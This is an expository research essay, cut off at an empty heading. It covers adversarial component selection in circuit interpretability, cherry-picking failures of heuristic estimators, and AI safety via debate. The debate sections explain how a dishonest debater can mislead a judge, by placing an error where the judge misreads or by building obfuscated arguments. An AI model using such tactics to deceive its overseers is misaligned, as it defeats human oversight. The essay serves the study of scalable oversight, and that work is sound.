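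Interactions between components make a single ranking unreliable. If C suppresses whatever A writes and does nothing by itself, measuring C alone gives an effect of zero. The minimiser still finds C because it measures C again after A has been added to the list. The players must therefore recompute the effects after every move, which accounts for most of the computation.

Even then, a greedy player can miss components that work only in combination. In the small circuit with inputs z₁ and z₂, the estimate moves from 0 to 1 only after the estimator has all three necessary covariances. A maximiser that can add only one covariance per turn measures no gain from any of them, so it passes on its first turn. Allowing three arguments per turn solves this case, but 156 components can form more than 600,000 groups of three.

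Once the maximiser has listed the main path, adding its backup changes nothing, so neither player has a reason to name the backup, no matter how long arguments are allowed to be. Finding backups still requires a test that removes components. Trying every combination could in theory uncover them all, but *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* warns that this turns circuit discovery into an NP problem.

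Better players do not always produce a better list. Suppose component A adds 4 to the score, D adds 5, and S subtracts 6 but only while D is active, so the whole network scores 3. A greedy maximiser starts with D, which gives an estimate of 5. The minimiser then picks S, which lowers it to −1. The maximiser adds A, which completes the list and brings the estimate to the correct value of 3.

A maximiser that can look three turns ahead opens with A instead. The minimiser's best reply is S, which doesn't change the estimate yet but means that adding D would now lower it by 1. The maximiser passes, and the game ends with an estimate of 4 and without either player adding D. If there were a fourth turn, the minimiser would add D itself. A turn limit that causes no problems with greedy players can therefore lead to components being left out when the players plan around it.

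### Learned policies

Training a policy to choose components could reduce the computation each game needs, because the policy would learn from many networks or behaviours which components tend to be good moves, instead of trying them all every time. Khadka's system is a one-player version of this. Its policy starts with the 3,000 candidate connections for a behaviour and removes some with each action until it chooses to stop. An action removes either a batch of 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections or all the remaining outputs of one component, and the system runs the model once after each action. Removing 2,500 connections in batches of 30 would take 84 runs, although training the policy takes many more.

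Within a batch, the policy picks one connection at a time to remove and rescores the rest after each pick, so it can avoid removing two connections that matter only together. Removals are permanent, as additions are in the game.

Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours and then applied it to seven others without further training. For choosing a pronoun that fits a person's name, it kept 628 connections and reached a faithfulness of 0.997. For a simple syllogism, it kept 1,175 connections and reached only 0.826, but brief extra training raised faithfulness to 0.920 and reduced the circuit to 290 connections. Khadka concludes that the skill transfers between behaviours, but the policy produces larger circuits and uses more compute than a separate search for each behaviour.

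The policy's reward increases as the policy removes connections, with a heavy penalty if faithfulness falls below a target. If two connections cancel exactly, removing both raises the reward without changing faithfulness. The policy therefore has an incentive to leave out B and C, and an opponent would change that incentive.

Two policies could instead receive opposite rewards for each change in the estimate. Khadka already rewards each action by the change it produces, and over a whole game these changes add up to the final estimate minus the starting one. Each player's reward would have to include the changes produced by its opponent's moves as well as its own. If the maximiser were rewarded only for its own moves, opening with D would earn it 5 points and S's reply would not reduce that reward. Two policies that learn from each other may also fail to settle on any strategy, a problem that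 Khadka's single policy does not have.

### Evidence that it finds what matters

Proponents expect adversarial selection to find most of the important components in practice, even though the estimate may not approach the true value. If adding an unlisted component would change the estimate a lot, one of the two players benefits from adding it and should soon do so. Redwood Research thought this kind of adversarial process was "fairly likely" to solve the problems it had found with causal scrubbing.

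The argument is plausible for components that have a large effect given what is already on the list. It is weaker for groups of components that work only in combination, and it doesn't apply to backup components. It also assumes that the players can find the strong moves and have enough turns to make them.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test on a trained network. Chan and colleagues listed the adversarial version as future work, and Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability a few months after publishing causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of Redwood's post, later commented on it that there had been little follow-up. He thought one reason was that the method makes people's explanations look bad, which he believed they were. He had also come to doubt that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of models larger than toys. If he is right, an opponent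 would keep finding components to add until the list was too long to be useful.

The most similar recent work, *Playing the network backward* (2026), describes a game in which two players move through a network's internal units. At each unit, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues. In the equilibrium the paper derives, the player continues where the unit's input is positive and stops where it is negative, so the game reproduces the network's calculation. The players do not compete to add components to an incomplete explanation, so the result is not evidence about whether such a competition finds the important ones.

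A first test could use the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which researchers already know well. The model is small enough that 3,700 evaluations would not need much computing power. The test would mainly check whether the minimiser selects the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, and whether the maximiser then selects positive heads that an unopposed search had left out. Adding or removing one component at a time might not be enough to produce these results. The name movers rely on earlier heads to determine which name to copy, so adding a single head with everything else ablated may not raise the score at all. The maximiser would probably have to add several heads at once, or the game would have to start from a partial circuit that already works.

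## Why the exchange need not approach the true value

The three-component game ended with the right number because the players continued until they had listed every component. Games on real networks have to stop long before that. In an appendix on cherry-picking, Christiano and colleagues show that two opposing sides, each playing optimally, can move an estimate further from the truth with every turn. They call this exchange a debate, although it has no judge. Their examples are sums of numbers, but the same arithmetic applies to a network whose components' contributions add up.

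Suppose a network's score is the sum of 300 contributions, of which 100 are worth +2 and 200 are worth −1, so the total is 0. An estimator that counts every unlisted component as 0 starts at the correct value. In each round, the maximiser then lists a component worth +2, the minimiser replies with one worth −1, and the estimate goes up by 1.

| Stage of the game | Components listed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
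| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 10 turns each | 20 | 10 |
| 50 turns each | 100 | 50 |
| 100 turns each | 200 | 100 |
| 50 more by the minimiser alone | 250 | 50 |
| 100 more by the minimiser alone | 300 | 0 |

After 100 turns each, the two sides have listed 200 of the 300 components and the error is 100, whereas listing 200 at random would leave a typical error of about 12. The maximiser then has nothing left to add, and the minimiser gradually brings the estimate back down, but the estimate is wrong from the first turn until the last.

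Both players have chosen their components as well as they could, and because each contribution is fixed, looking ahead would not help them. The maximiser's components are each twice as large as the minimiser's, but the minimiser has twice as many, so giving both players the same number of turns favours the maximiser.

### Sums that never run out of terms

A finite list protects the estimate in the end, because the maximiser eventually runs out of components. Christiano and colleagues remove that protection by using an infinite sum,

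X = Σ f(x)/x^s, for x = 1, 2, 3, …, with s between 1/2 and 1.

In the first version, each f(x) is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an argument reveals the value of one term. The terms shrink slowly. With s = 0.75, the hundredth term is about ±0.03 and the ten-thousandth is ±0.001.

Because s is above 1/2, the sum has finite variance, Σ 1/x^(2s), and converges with probability 1. But s is also below 1, so the positive terms alone add up to infinity, as do the negative terms. A single policy that reveals only positive terms can therefore push the estimate arbitrarily high, no matter how many terms the estimator already has.

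In this version, an opponent solves the problem. Both players do best by revealing their largest terms first, which means working outwards from x = 1. Half the terms are positive and half are negative, so the m-th term of each sign lies near position 2m. After 10,000 turns each, the players have revealed nearly all of the first 20,000 terms. Chance usually puts one side slightly ahead, which leaves around 140 terms without a counterpart, but each of these is only 0.0006 in size, and together they come to about 0.08. This leftover keeps shrinking as the game goes on, so the estimate approaches the true sum.

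### When one side's arguments are more efficient

The second version changes only the values of f. Each f(x) is now 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. The average is still zero, so the expected total is still zero, and the sum still converges. For s = 0.75, its standard deviation is about 2.3.

One term in three is positive, so the m-th positive term lies near position 3m. Two in three are negative, so the m-th negative term lies near position 3m/2. On turn i the players therefore move the estimate by about

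+2/(3i)^s and −1/(3i/2)^s.

The first is larger than the second by a factor of 2^(1−s), whatever the turn. With s = 0.75 that factor is about 1.19, which means that the maximiser's argument is always worth 19% more than the reply. Adding up k turns each gives

estimate ≈ (2/3^s) Σ i^(−s) − (2^s/3^s) Σ i^(−s) = ((2 − 2^s)/3^s) Σ i^(−s),

where i runs from 1 to k. Since s is below 1, 2^s is less than 2 and the fraction is positive. The sum of i^(−s) grows without limit for the same reason, so the estimate goes to infinity although the quantity being estimated is finite.

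For s = 0.75 the fraction is about 0.14, and the estimate grows slowly.

| Turns each | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 17 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 99 |

After a million turns, the estimate is more than seven standard deviations from zero. These figures assume that the positive and negative terms are evenly spaced. In any particular sum, random variation in the early terms shifts the later figures up or down by a roughly constant amount but doesn't affect the growth.

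The excess arises because the maximiser moves through the positions faster than the minimiser. After 10,000 turns each, the maximiser has reached about position 30,000 and the minimiser only about 15,000. Together they have revealed every term up to 15,000, and with even spacing those terms add up to about −0.5, which is nearly the true value. But the maximiser has also revealed about 5,000 positive terms between 15,000 and 30,000, which add 5.6, and the minimiser has not yet reached any of the 10,000 negative terms that offset them. The gap between the two positions widens with every turn.

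Without players, the estimator could read the first 20,000 terms in order, using the same number of arguments and leaving a typical error of about 0.17.

### Other rules for taking turns

Giving the minimiser two turns for each of the maximiser's would stop the drift in this sum, because both players would then move outwards at the same speed. But choosing that ratio requires knowing that negative terms are twice as common. Researchers studying a network don't know how its positive and negative components are distributed, and the wrong ratio could create a drift where equal turns would cause none.

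Another option is to drop the limit on turns and let the game run until both players pass under the minimum-effect rule. In the game with 300 components, this does worse than equal turns. With a minimum of 1.5, the maximiser can list all 100 of its components and the minimiser none, so the game ends with an estimate of 200. A minimum of 0.5 gives the correct answer, but only because the players list every component.

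In the infinite sum, lowering the minimum makes the estimate worse. With s = 0.75 and a minimum of 0.001, the maximiser can reveal positive terms out to about position 25,000, while the minimiser must stop at 10,000, so the estimate is about 7 too high. With a minimum of 0.0001, it is about 15 too high. A rule that treats both sides alike term by term still favours the maximiser, because its terms stay above the minimum for longer.

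### A bounded quantity that never settles

An estimate can only go to infinity if nothing limits the quantity. One might hope that a proof that X lies between −1 and 1 would keep the damage small and force the estimate to settle. Christiano and colleagues give an example where it does not. They take the sum with equally likely signs, set s = 2/3, and clip every running total to the range from −1 to 1, so that a total of 5 counts as 1. X is the value on which the clipped totals settle:

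X = inf over n of sup over N > n of σ( Σ f(x)/x^(2/3) ), for x from 1 to N,

where σ does the clipping. The inf and sup give X a definite value between −1 and 1 even for someone who cannot prove that the totals settle at all.

Suppose a policy reveals negative terms until they add up to less than −100. The whole sum has a variance of about 3.6 (a standard deviation of about 1.9). To bring the total back above −1, the unrevealed terms would have to contribute more than 99, and the chance that they ever do is below 1%. A sensible estimator should then put X very close to −1. If the policy next reveals positive terms until the total passes 100, the same reasoning puts X very close to 1. The positive terms and the negative terms each have an infinite sum, so the policy can always reverse the estimate again.

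Each reversal takes more terms than the one before. Reaching −100 requires about 150,000 negative terms, getting from there to 100 requires about 1.2 million positive ones, and returning to −100 requires nearly 4 million more negative ones. The true X stays the same throughout, and may well be somewhere in the middle of the range. If arguments can be of any length, the side that speaks last decides the estimate.

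In that example, one policy chooses the direction each time. Christiano and colleagues add, without giving details, that combining the example with a variant of the 2 and −1 sum makes an alternating debate oscillate forever too. One way to do this would be to switch the sign of the rare, large terms from one stretch of the sum to the next, with each stretch much longer than the last. The advantage would then keep changing sides, and the clipped estimate would swing between its limits.

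Because of examples like these, they require only that, after any set of misleading arguments, some further argument can raise the estimated probability of the true statement above zero. This is weaker than requiring that some argument for a true statement hold up against every later objection. They also sketch a version that limits the length of the reply, allowing longer replies to longer misleading arguments. They think some requirement of this kind is plausible, but doubt that their allowance for length fully deals with cherry-picking.

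### Which quantities are at risk

Christiano and colleagues think these failures occur only for quantities they call "poorly behaved". They want an estimator that, once given a good heuristic argument, keeps about the same estimate even if someone later adds misleading arguments. If a subtler kind of cherry-picking could distort the estimate of any quantity, that aim would be impossible, and they say it would call the whole project into question.

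Many quantities do seem to be safe. One test case is the number of twin primes below 2^256, which the standard heuristic puts above 10^72. A cherry-picker could check individual pairs and report only those in which both numbers are prime, but a million such reports would change the estimate by about one part in 10^66. Another is the probability that a randomly chosen input makes SHA-256, a widely used scrambling function, output 256 zeros. The heuristic answer is 2^(−256). Arguments that change it by a similar amount are easy to find, but one that raised it to 2^(−128) would be a major discovery in codebreaking.

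A debate with equal turns is one particular way of reordering a series. The order doesn't affect the total if the series converges absolutely, meaning that it still has a finite total after every negative term is made positive. But if the series converges only because its positive and negative terms cancel, Bernhard Riemann showed that it can be reordered to produce any total.

The 2 and −1 sum converges absolutely when s is above 1. The total of the maximiser's unanswered terms then shrinks towards zero, so the estimate approaches the true value. With s = 2, that total is about 0.02 after ten turns each and 0.002 after a hundred. When s is exactly 1, it stays at about 0.46 however long the game lasts, so the estimate converges to the wrong value.

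Christiano and colleagues are disappointed that a proven bound on the quantity isn't enough to guarantee that a heuristic estimator settles. They suspect that some counterpart of absolute convergence would guarantee it, but they do not know how to define one. Each term in a sum has a fixed size, so the sizes can be added up. But how much an argument such as "track this covariance" changes the estimate can depend on which arguments came before it, so there is no obvious size to add up.

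### Networks with a limited number of turns

A network has finitely many components, so the estimate can't go to infinity, and the game ends once every component has been listed. In practice, the important quantity is the error that remains when the players run out of turns, which depends on how the components' effects are distributed.

Suppose each of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small is independently worth 2 or −1 units, with the same probabilities as before. The total then has a standard deviation of about 253 units. A game that lists 500 connections, 250 from each side, ends with an estimate about 250 units too high, an error about as large as the initial uncertainty. Listing 500 connections at random would not introduce this error, but it would reduce the uncertainty only from 253 to 251 units.

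If a few connections accounted for nearly all of the effect, the players would soon list them and the error would be small, as in the sum with s = 2. Some evidence suggests that effects in real networks are less concentrated. For example, Khadka's 3,000 top-ranked GPT-2 small connections did not fully reproduce the model's predictions on the documentation task. The approximate ranking may explain part of the shortfall, but a shortfall would also be expected if many small effects together made a difference. The drift requires the small effects on one side to be systematically rarer and larger than those on the other, and nobody seems to have measured whether they are.

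The proof concerns the estimate and casts little doubt on the list of components. In the infinite sum, after each side has taken 10,000 turns, the list includes all of the first 15,000 terms, which have the greatest effect on the total. The list would be useful to a researcher who only wanted to know which terms were large, even though the estimate kept getting worse. One can therefore consistently expect adversarial selection to find important components while doubting its final estimate. A monitor for unusual mechanisms needs both the important components and an accurate estimate, because it compares the estimate with the network's actual score.

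### Taking account of how arguments were chosen

In all of these examples, the estimator treats a term the maximiser picked as if it were picked at random. Christiano and colleagues point out that an estimator that took into account how the players choose could correct for this.

In the game with 300 components, the estimator can do much better if it also knows that each component was worth +2 with probability 1/3 and −1 otherwise, and that each player always lists its largest remaining component. At the start, it should expect about 100 components worth +2, give or take 8. After each player has taken 50 turns, the estimator has learned that at least 50 components are worth +2. That was already practically certain, so its estimate should stay near 0 instead of rising to 50. When the maximiser first passes, the estimator learns that exactly 100 components are worth +2, so the other 200 must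 be worth −1 and the total must be 0. It can give this exact answer with 100 components still unlisted.

The correction is just as strong in the infinite sum. If the maximiser always reveals the earliest remaining positive term, every term it skips must be negative. Once the maximiser reaches position 30,000, the estimator can work out every term up to that point, including the 10,000 that nobody has revealed. The typical error falls from more than 5 to about 0.15.

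A heuristic estimator, as described in the 2022 paper, cannot make these corrections because it has no information about where its arguments came from. One of the six properties Christiano and colleagues want it to have is that repeating or rearranging the arguments leaves the estimate unchanged, so the order of turns can't count as evidence. A pass can't either, because it adds no argument to the set.

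The corrections also depend on the policies playing as described. If the maximiser overlooked one positive term in every hundred, the estimator would wrongly count those terms as negative, and by position 30,000 the estimate would be about 0.5 too low. A trained policy could easily miss that many. In a network, effects can also take any value, so the end of a game only limits the size of each unlisted effect, and the sum of many small ones can still be large.

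Measuring a random sample of the unlisted components would correct the estimate with less work. In the game with 300 components, after each player has taken 100 turns, ten components drawn at random from the remaining 100 would all be worth −1. The estimated total for those 100 would then be −100, which brings the overall estimate back to 0. The sample measures the remainder without explaining it, and in a network where components interact, each measurement would depend on which components are already listed.

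### An estimator that cannot predict its own errors

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, approached the behaviour of estimators from another direction. They propose that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it ought to have corrected any error it could foresee. One formal version, which they call iterated estimation, uses two sets of arguments, a smaller set Π′ contained in a larger set Π:

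G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

When the estimator has only the smaller set, its estimate should equal its best prediction of the estimate it would produce after receiving the larger set.

The running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit counts as 4.5 and the estimate is 90. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and that of √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. The actual sum of all twenty digits is 78. Before anyone computes the digit for √101, no one can tell whether it will raise or lower the estimate, so the best guess at the next estimate is 90.

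This changes if the maximiser chooses which digit to reveal. The largest of twenty random digits is nearly always an 8 or a 9, so the estimator should expect its next estimate to be about 94. It can predict this rise even though it could not predict the value of a digit chosen in advance. Iterated estimation as written applies to fixed sets of arguments, so an estimator could satisfy it and still be misled this way.

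Nine of the digits are 5 or more, and revealing only those nine gives an estimate of 109.5, much further from the true value of 78 than the starting estimate of 90. An opponent greatly reduces this error. If the players take turns revealing the digit that moves the estimate furthest their way, the estimate is 88 after four turns each, 83 after six and 79 after nine. It has little room to drift because there are only twenty digits and none can move it by more than 4.5.

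Christiano, Hilton and colleagues list cherry-picking as an open challenge, separate from the problem of merging honest arguments. They ask what an estimator should return for a sum when an argument computes all of the positive terms and none of the negative ones. It could return the total of the positive terms, but researchers would then need another measure to rate the argument as poor (they suggest surprise accounting, which penalizes an argument for each computation it presents). Alternatively, the estimator itself could be required to detect the selection. Christiano and colleagues don't settle on either answer.

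They also did not find a formal version of their principle that satisfied them. An estimator could meet the iterated estimation rule by treating questions about its own output as a special case, without giving more sensible estimates on other questions. They then tried requiring errors to average zero over a chosen distribution of problems, but this ran into computational barriers even for simple problems, and the choice of distribution seemed arbitrary. A zero average would also not rule out large errors on individual problems when an adversary picks the arguments separately for each one.

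ARC has since changed what it wants an argument to do. Someone at ARC described the new plan in a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critical account by a former ARC researcher. One explanation, about as large as the network, is learned during training and then has to work for typical questions about that network. Estimators with more compute would calculate the unstructured details themselves. The commenter does not discuss cherry-picking, but an explanation built before anyone has asked a particular question is harder to slant towards a particular answer. Some cherry-picking is still possible, because a very specific question may need extra advice about as long as the question itself, and whoever supplies that advice can choose it for its effect.

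## What debate before a judge guarantees about the step it singles out

The estimates in the last section drifted because the estimator counted every unlisted component as zero. In a judged debate, each player first commits to an answer to the whole question, so the parts nobody examines still count towards that answer.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge without help. Two debaters state their answers to a question, then take turns making a limited number of short statements. A person decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues think has to be tested separately in each setting.

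In one example, the question is where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it believes no further statement would change the judge's mind.

Everything relevant to the choice forms a tree, in which objections branch off from claims and replies branch off from objections. In this literature, an argument usually means all or much of such a tree, rather than a single addition to a list. The debate follows only one branch, but each side attacks whatever it considers weakest in the other's case, so if both are strong debaters, the result on that branch is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where the best first move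 depends on every possible continuation, but a novice can learn something about that move by watching two strong players finish one game.

The debaters never list all the relevant points, such as Bali's nicer beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. If Alice had responded to Bali by suggesting Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska. The debate is only needed in training, and afterwards the system can state its answer without one.

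### A sum with one wrong subtotal

Suppose the question is what these eight numbers add up to:

3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6.

Alice says a list of eight numbers adds up to 33, but the correct total is 31. The judge has time to look up one number and do a few additions, but not to check the whole list. When Bob disputes the total, the rules require Alice to give subtotals for the first four numbers and the last four. Her subtotals have to add up to 33, or the judge will notice the mismatch. Correct subtotals would add up to 31, so at least one of hers must be wrong, and Bob challenges it.

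| Round | Claim in dispute | Alice's subtotals | True subtotals | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight add up to 33 | 11 and 22 | 9 and 22 | The first four |
| 2 | The first four add up to 11 | 4 and 7 | 4 and 5 | The third and fourth |
| 3 | The third and fourth add up to 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 1 | The fourth |

The judge looks up the fourth number, finds a 1 where Alice claimed a 3, and rules for Bob. This took three additions and one look-up. Doubling the length of the list adds one round, so a list of a million numbers takes 20 rounds. If Alice had given the right total, all her subtotals could have been right too, and any challenge would have ended at a number she had reported correctly.

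This method also works on the 300 contributions from the last section, where the estimate was still off by 100 after each debater had taken 100 turns. Alice says the total is 0, and after at most nine rounds the judge measures a single component. A debater no longer gains by presenting only the components worth +2, because the subtotals have to include the components worth −1.

But the debate doesn't show which numbers are important. It ended at a 1, one of the two smallest numbers on the list, and the 9 never came up. Alice determined where the debate would end by choosing where to put the error.

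In the network where A and B each add 4 and C subtracts 4, the judge can rule correctly without anyone learning that B and C are large. If Alice gives the correct score of 4, she can split it into 4 for A and 0 for B and C together. Both subtotals are true, so if Bob challenges A, the judge measures it and rules for Alice. If Alice instead ignores C and gives a score of 8, she claims 4 for B and C together. Bob challenges that subtotal, and she splits it into 4 for B and 0 for C. The judge measures C, finds −4 and rules against her. The debate uncovers C only because Alice's false answer depended on it.

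A researcher who wants a complete list has to make completeness part of the question. Alice could claim, for example, that adding any component missing from her list would change the score by less than 2. Bob could then refute her by naming one exception. If her list contains just A, he can name B, which raises the score from 4 to 8. The debate only tests the list, so Alice still needs a way to produce it.

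### Why longer debates can settle harder questions

To describe the power of debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Each extra turn either enlarges the class of questions H can settle or leaves it the same size.

| Who speaks | When the answer is yes | Class |
|---|---|---|
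| Nobody | H accepts the question | P |
| Alice | There is an x that H accepts | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | There is an x that H accepts whatever y Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| Both, for a polynomial number of turns | Alice has a winning reply at every turn | PSPACE |

The completeness test for circuits fits the third row. Alice names a circuit, Bob names a set of components to remove, and the judge has to check only that set, no matter how many sets Bob could have chosen. Perfect play would settle whether a circuit passes the test, but it would not improve the test, so Alice would still win with the explanation that lists only A.

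PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, even if the computation takes exponentially long. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play over a polynomial number of turns gives the right answer. The proof uses a standard theorem that every such problem can be written as a chain of the form "there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ …", ending in a condition that is easy to check. Alice chooses the values after "there is", Bob chooses the values after "for every", and the judge checks the condition.

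Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example. Checking whether one number is prime is easy, but there are 2ⁿ numbers of up to n bits, and the best method they knew of in 2018 needed about 2^(n/2) steps to count the primes among them. In a debate, Alice states the count for the full range and for its lower half, and the judge subtracts to get the upper half's count. Bob says which half's count is wrong, and they split that half again, continuing until one number is left. For 100-bit numbers this takes about 100 rounds, and then the judge tests that number. The same method can check a simulation with exponentially many steps, as long as each step is deterministic.

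The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may require unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half Alice got wrong, even if each half contains 2⁹⁹ numbers. The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that any evidence the debaters reveal is genuine, like the image pixels in the paper's experiment. Irving and colleagues call their results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

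### How little the judge has to read

A debate can be long even if the judge checks only one step of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the minimum number of bits the judge needs to read, from the question and the transcript combined, to reach the right verdict.

Their main method, cross-examination, replaces repeated halving with one long statement and one reply. Suppose a circuit of s gates computes the answer, and each gate has two inputs. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, or accepts her account. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the values Alice gave for that gate and its two inputs. The total is

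log₂ s + 3.

For a circuit of 1,024 gates, that is 13 bits.

The judge can't read many fewer bits than this. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the ones before it, can reach at most 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all n bits in the question, the judge must be able to reach them all, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. Letting the judge choose bits at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

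Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine these results to show that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a hint of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the question. A question of a million bits needs at least 20 queries if every bit matters, so they are too optimistic in concluding that around 20 are enough however complex the problem is. With n equal to a million, the method above needs about 23 queries if the circuit has n gates, 43 if it has n² and 63 if it has n³, which are still very small numbers.

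The count leaves out the debaters' work. Alice has to write out the whole computation, and the results assume that she and Bob have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case where the debaters have limited computing power as an open problem.

Because the judge reads so little, the verdict also depends heavily on the judge getting one check right. Suppose that in the sum of eight numbers, the judge always misreads the fourth number as a 3. Alice's claim of 33 now wins, because she put her error where the judge can't see it. If the judge misread one number in a thousand, it would hardly matter in a random check of a long list, but a debater who knows which number it is can steer every debate there. Several judges wouldn't help if they all made the same mistake.

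### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Repeated halving works only if Bob knows which half is wrong. Suppose a sum has 1,024 terms that are slow to compute, and Bob has a shortcut that gives the total but no subtotals, so he knows only that Alice's total is wrong. If she has misstated one term, he has to guess the correct half ten times in a row, and his chance of reaching that term is 1 in 1,024. Checking one term at random gives him the same chance of finding it, so halving doesn't help.

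Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this happens in real debates. While testing debate with human judges and debaters, largely on physics questions, they fixed several weaknesses, including one that resembles cherry-picking. A dishonest debater could make a set of true claims whose overall implication was misleading, which left the honest debater with no false claim to challenge. Barnes and Christiano therefore added to each round a claim about whether the other claims, taken together, supported the answer, so that the honest debater could challenge that claim instead. In the sum, the rule that the subtotals must add up serves the same purpose.

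One set of debate rules deals with ambiguity, where a debater says something vague and later decides what it meant. When a debater makes a statement, a copy of that debater is saved, and the opponent can question the copy later. The copy doesn't know which branch the debate has followed since, so it can't tailor its answers.

They found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments. Such an argument has a few flawed steps among a great many sound ones, and neither debater knows where the flaws are. Both know the conclusion is false, but the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

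Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Efficient tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factors other than itself, because it has none below X and none above X. One of these two claims must be false. But an honest debater who could reliably tell which one, and do the same each time the dishonest debater split a range again, could factor the number.

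If the honest debater offers a proof that the test for factors is reliable, the dishonest debater can respond in the same way and say that some step of the proof must be wrong, though it isn't clear which. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater says the other's contains an error somewhere. Every step in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. If the dishonest argument has one flaw in a million steps, a judge who checks a thousand of them at random will find it in about one debate in a thousand.

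Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that errors in a short proof are much easier to find than factors. But for every physics question they were studying, they thought a debater could construct a dishonest argument that a judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. After many repetitions, either the answer is right or the argument contains many false subclaims that make the answer easy to support, and the debater doesn't have to know which ones are false.

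Telling the judge to distrust any long argument that fails if a single step is wrong would also rule out many honest arguments. The honest physics arguments that were partly written out already had about 30 claims with less than half the tree complete. At the endpoints, the debaters disagreed at most about whether a claim was 96% or almost 100% certain, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

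The problem arises because an argument that people can check may be far longer than the reasoning that led an AI to the answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may be unable even to write out the longer argument, although its own computation was short. The debaters therefore have to explore a small part of the argument, using their own knowledge to choose which part. Experts may be right to trust an answer because of long experience, but that experience may not help them find an error in an argument written for a layperson.

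With debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, meaning those for which one side can supply a short proof that a polynomial-time judge with access to random numbers can check. Most computer scientists expect MA to be far smaller than PSPACE. In practice, a judge can trust an argument only if checking random steps would have revealed any unsoundness. This is possible for small arguments and for arguments so robust that only a large number of flaws could overturn them.

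### Letting one side answer with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) builds a protocol around such robust arguments. An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoided obfuscation by making the debaters write out the full argument, which loses the benefit of examining only one branch. The new protocol examines only one branch, but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, supplies the argument, and Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each part is to be true.

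1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward if a random draw with Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, about right or too low, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities provisionally marks each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule works out whether the original claim would then hold. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named and loses if it differs in the other direction.
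5. Alice chooses one subclaim to pursue. It becomes the claim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it carries over.
6. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Alice's reward in each round is

weight × direction × (result − Bob's probability),

where the result is 1 for true and 0 for false, and the direction is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob receives the opposite amount.

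Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to challenge the false one, and he would pick it correctly one time in ten. Under the newer rules, he can give the main claim a probability of 0 and say that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely. Any draw from these probabilities makes the main claim false, as he said, so Alice gains nothing in that round.

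She then has to choose a subclaim, and Bob considers each one 90% likely. If she says this is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. Saying it is too high also averages to zero, so Bob has defeated the argument without finding its flaw.

Bob's probabilities for combinations of subclaims matter because treating the ten subclaims as independent would contradict his probability of 0 for the main claim. If each had a 90% chance of being true, all ten would be true in about 35% of draws, and Alice could profit by saying that the 0 was too low.

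Now suppose that all ten subclaims are true, and Bob gives the same probabilities to discredit an honest argument. Alice can pick any subclaim and say that 90% is too low. A human judge confirms the subclaim, and she gains 0.1 every time. A single debate looks much the same whether or not Alice is honest, but on average she does better when she is.

### Stability

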